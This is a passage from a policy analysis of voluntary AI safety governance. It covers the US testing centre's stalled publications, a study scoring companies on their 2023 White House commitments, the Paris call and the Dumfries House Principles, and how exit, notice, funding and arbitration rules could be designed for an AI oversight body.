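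The pause in publication outlasted its stated reason. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. At the end of September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of that order.

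In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, a move that a White House official blamed on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing. Its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

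Five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had testing agreements with the American government in late 2026. Meta was not among those CAISI named in May. None of the five had publicly withdrawn by early December, although they no longer received public, independent verdicts on their models. This removed one reason for joining, but it helped any developer whose results would have been embarrassing.

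Congress could make the centre steadier by giving it a permanent basis in law. Members had introduced bills to do so, but none had passed when the May agreements were announced. Even with such a law, a president could appoint a weak director or Congress could cut the budget. Developers can protect themselves a little by also working with Britain's institute, which may not change course when the American centre does.

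### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The longest public record of AI companies' voluntary promises starts with eight commitments that fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments had no fixed end date, but the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

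Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. Two people independently scored each of the 16 companies on every question. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024.

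The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and Apple did worst with 13 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies with large safety teams are more likely both to join and to publish, so the gap doesn't prove that the Forum made its members more careful.

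Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but the companies' listed scores fit the lower figure.) The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several companies received full scores because they didn't make models that produce either.

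These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The low score for model weights may therefore be partly due to sensible secrecy. But for every security question, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

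The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked at one date and had no earlier scores to compare, so a company that was already doing the work in 2022 would look the same as one that started because it had signed. The scores can't show whether companies lost interest over time, either. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies make this visible next time by reporting what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after signing.

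The wording also affected which companies had obligations. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Read literally, it would have let a company that always stayed behind the leaders sign without ever having to do anything. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

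Two international texts from late 2026 differed in how much they asked of companies and in who supported them. Governments and companies signed the Paris call on 9 November at a meeting organised by President Macron. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil-society groups as signatories, including LawZero and SaferAI. On 4 December King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, had held confidential talks with the industry to draft them.

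The Paris call is much more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish their systems' known risks, accept outside tests and build ways to shut the systems down. The signatories also agreed to add non-sensitive test results to a shared public collection in a standard format. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

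The Principles mostly describe what AI should be like. They say AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", WSOC-TV reports, and that humans must stay in control. The National quotes a more practical line, that developers and the companies that deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But the drafters did not intend the Principles to shape regulation. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says they contain no reporting duty and that no company formally signed them, although the companies helped write and reportedly agreed to them.

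| | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters | Governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to the launch |
| Main request to developers | Outside evaluation, incident warnings, ways to shut systems down | Safe and honest design, human control, shared responsibility |
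| Main request to governments | Clear liability, channels for whistleblowers | International agreement on red lines, such as AI that copies itself |
| Who stayed out | US and Chinese governments, Google, Meta | Meta and xAI were not named among the guests |
| Enforcement | None announced | None |
| Source | A Haber; ABC Color; BetaKit | Freedom Bunker; The National |

Google's DeepMind laboratory helped launch the Principles less than a month after Google stayed out of the Paris call. The Principles' lighter demands may explain this, which would fit the usual trade-off between wide membership and demanding duties. But Google hasn't publicly explained its decisions, and another possible reason is that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is British and had personally argued for international standards. Meta's absence from the palace is weaker evidence, because Meta may not have been invited.

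Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were among the governments that attended the Paris meeting but were not on the first list of signatories. The US Treasury Secretary also took part. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The call remains open, so some of these governments may still sign.

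The French presidency's statement about the call gave no timetable and no penalties, so a signatory could do very little for a year without clearly breaking its word, and the public would have trouble noticing. The shared collection of test results would be the easiest promise to check, because anyone could see whose results were missing. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to go further by having leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. The American and Chinese governments both belong to the G20, so he would have to persuade them to agree to something neither accepted in Paris.

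### Terms, notice and duties after leaving

A body's charter can make it harder for members to leave when membership stops benefiting them, but companies will take those rules into account before they join. The developer in the earlier example gains 10 in its first year. Suppose there is an even chance that it will gain 10 every year after that or that the public will lose interest and it will lose 20 every year instead. Its total over four years depends on when the charter allows it to leave.

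| Exit rule | If the public stays interested | If the public loses interest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave at any time | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Leave after a year's notice | 40 | −10 | 15 |
| No exit for four years | 40 | −50 | −5 |

The developer would join under either of the first two rules but refuse a four-year commitment. A year's notice costs it 10 on average and gives the other members a year to adjust.

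**A fixed term with renewal** prevents members from leaving as soon as public attention fades, and sets a date for fixing rules that no longer work. The Accord's brands stayed for five years and then agreed on a new version. But renewal risks giving each party a veto, as it did when four airlines' reporting programmes lapsed. Founders could reduce this risk by having the body continue unless a majority votes to end it, while letting individual members leave at the end of each term. They should also choose the length carefully, because a long term will put off any company that fears falling behind.

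**Notice before exit** protects the other members from a sudden departure, especially after an election. The United States gave formal notice in November 2019 that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Under the treaty's rules, it left a year later, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won, and Biden rejoined within four months. The notice period and the treaty's ban on leaving in the first three years kept the absence short. However, a departing member may do only the minimum while still receiving the others' confidential warnings. AI developers may also find a year's notice harder to accept than governments do, because a developer can release several models in that time.

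**Continuing duties for leavers** are meant to stop members from taking the benefits of membership and then leaving before they have to meet their obligations. Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its average emissions over the years 2008 to 2012. In December 2011, when its emissions were far above the target, it announced its withdrawal, which took effect about two weeks before the period ended. Canada thus avoided having to buy billions of dollars' worth of emission credits. An AI body could require former members to keep secrets they had received, finish reporting incidents from their time as members and fix dangers that inspectors had already found. These duties would be a small burden for a careful company. A company that suspects its own records contain something bad would worry about them much more and might not join, even though such companies most need inspecting.

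### Money, disputes and a public record

**Independent funding** protects a body against the threat that a large member will stop paying if it dislikes a finding. If six developers each pay $10 million of a body's $60 million annual budget, one departure removes a sixth of it. If one developer pays half, its departure could close the body, and the staff know this. Members could instead pay three years' fees in advance into a fund that they can't withdraw from. The body would then survive a dispute with a member, or a government that cut its support as abruptly as the American government changed its testing centre. But each developer would need $30 million on the day it joined, which would be an obstacle for a small company. Staff whose budget is safe for years may also take members' fair complaints less seriously, so the fund should still need refilling eventually.

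**Arbitration** matters when a member denies that it has broken a promise and the others have no way to settle the question. The union cases under the Accord produced money for repairs, but they took more than a year, and the parties kept the brands' names from the public. An AI developer might replace the model in question before a tribunal ruled. Arbitrators also need a definite promise to judge. They could decide whether a company had hired an auditor by the White House Accord's December deadline, for example, but could do little with a principle that AI should be honest. Gap's refusal suggests that an arbitration clause can deter companies from joining. Founders could reduce this deterrent by capping awards or by allowing arbitration only over fees, access for inspectors and confidentiality, at least during the first term.

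**A public record of attendance and contributions** is aimed at members that stop taking part without leaving. Each year, the body could publish whom a company sent to meetings, whether it paid its fees and whether it gave inspectors the access it had promised. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of company documents for this kind of evidence, and they still couldn't tell whether a company had done nothing or just hadn't reported what it did.

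If the body's public record showed how many incident reports each company had sent in, the most honest member might look the most dangerous, and the others would learn to report less. It would be safer to publish only whether each company had met a minimum standard for reporting, after an independent check. Even this could discourage a company from joining if it isn't sure it can keep up, because a company that stays out has no published record to embarrass it. The body could reduce that advantage by also publishing which companies it had invited and when each one declined.
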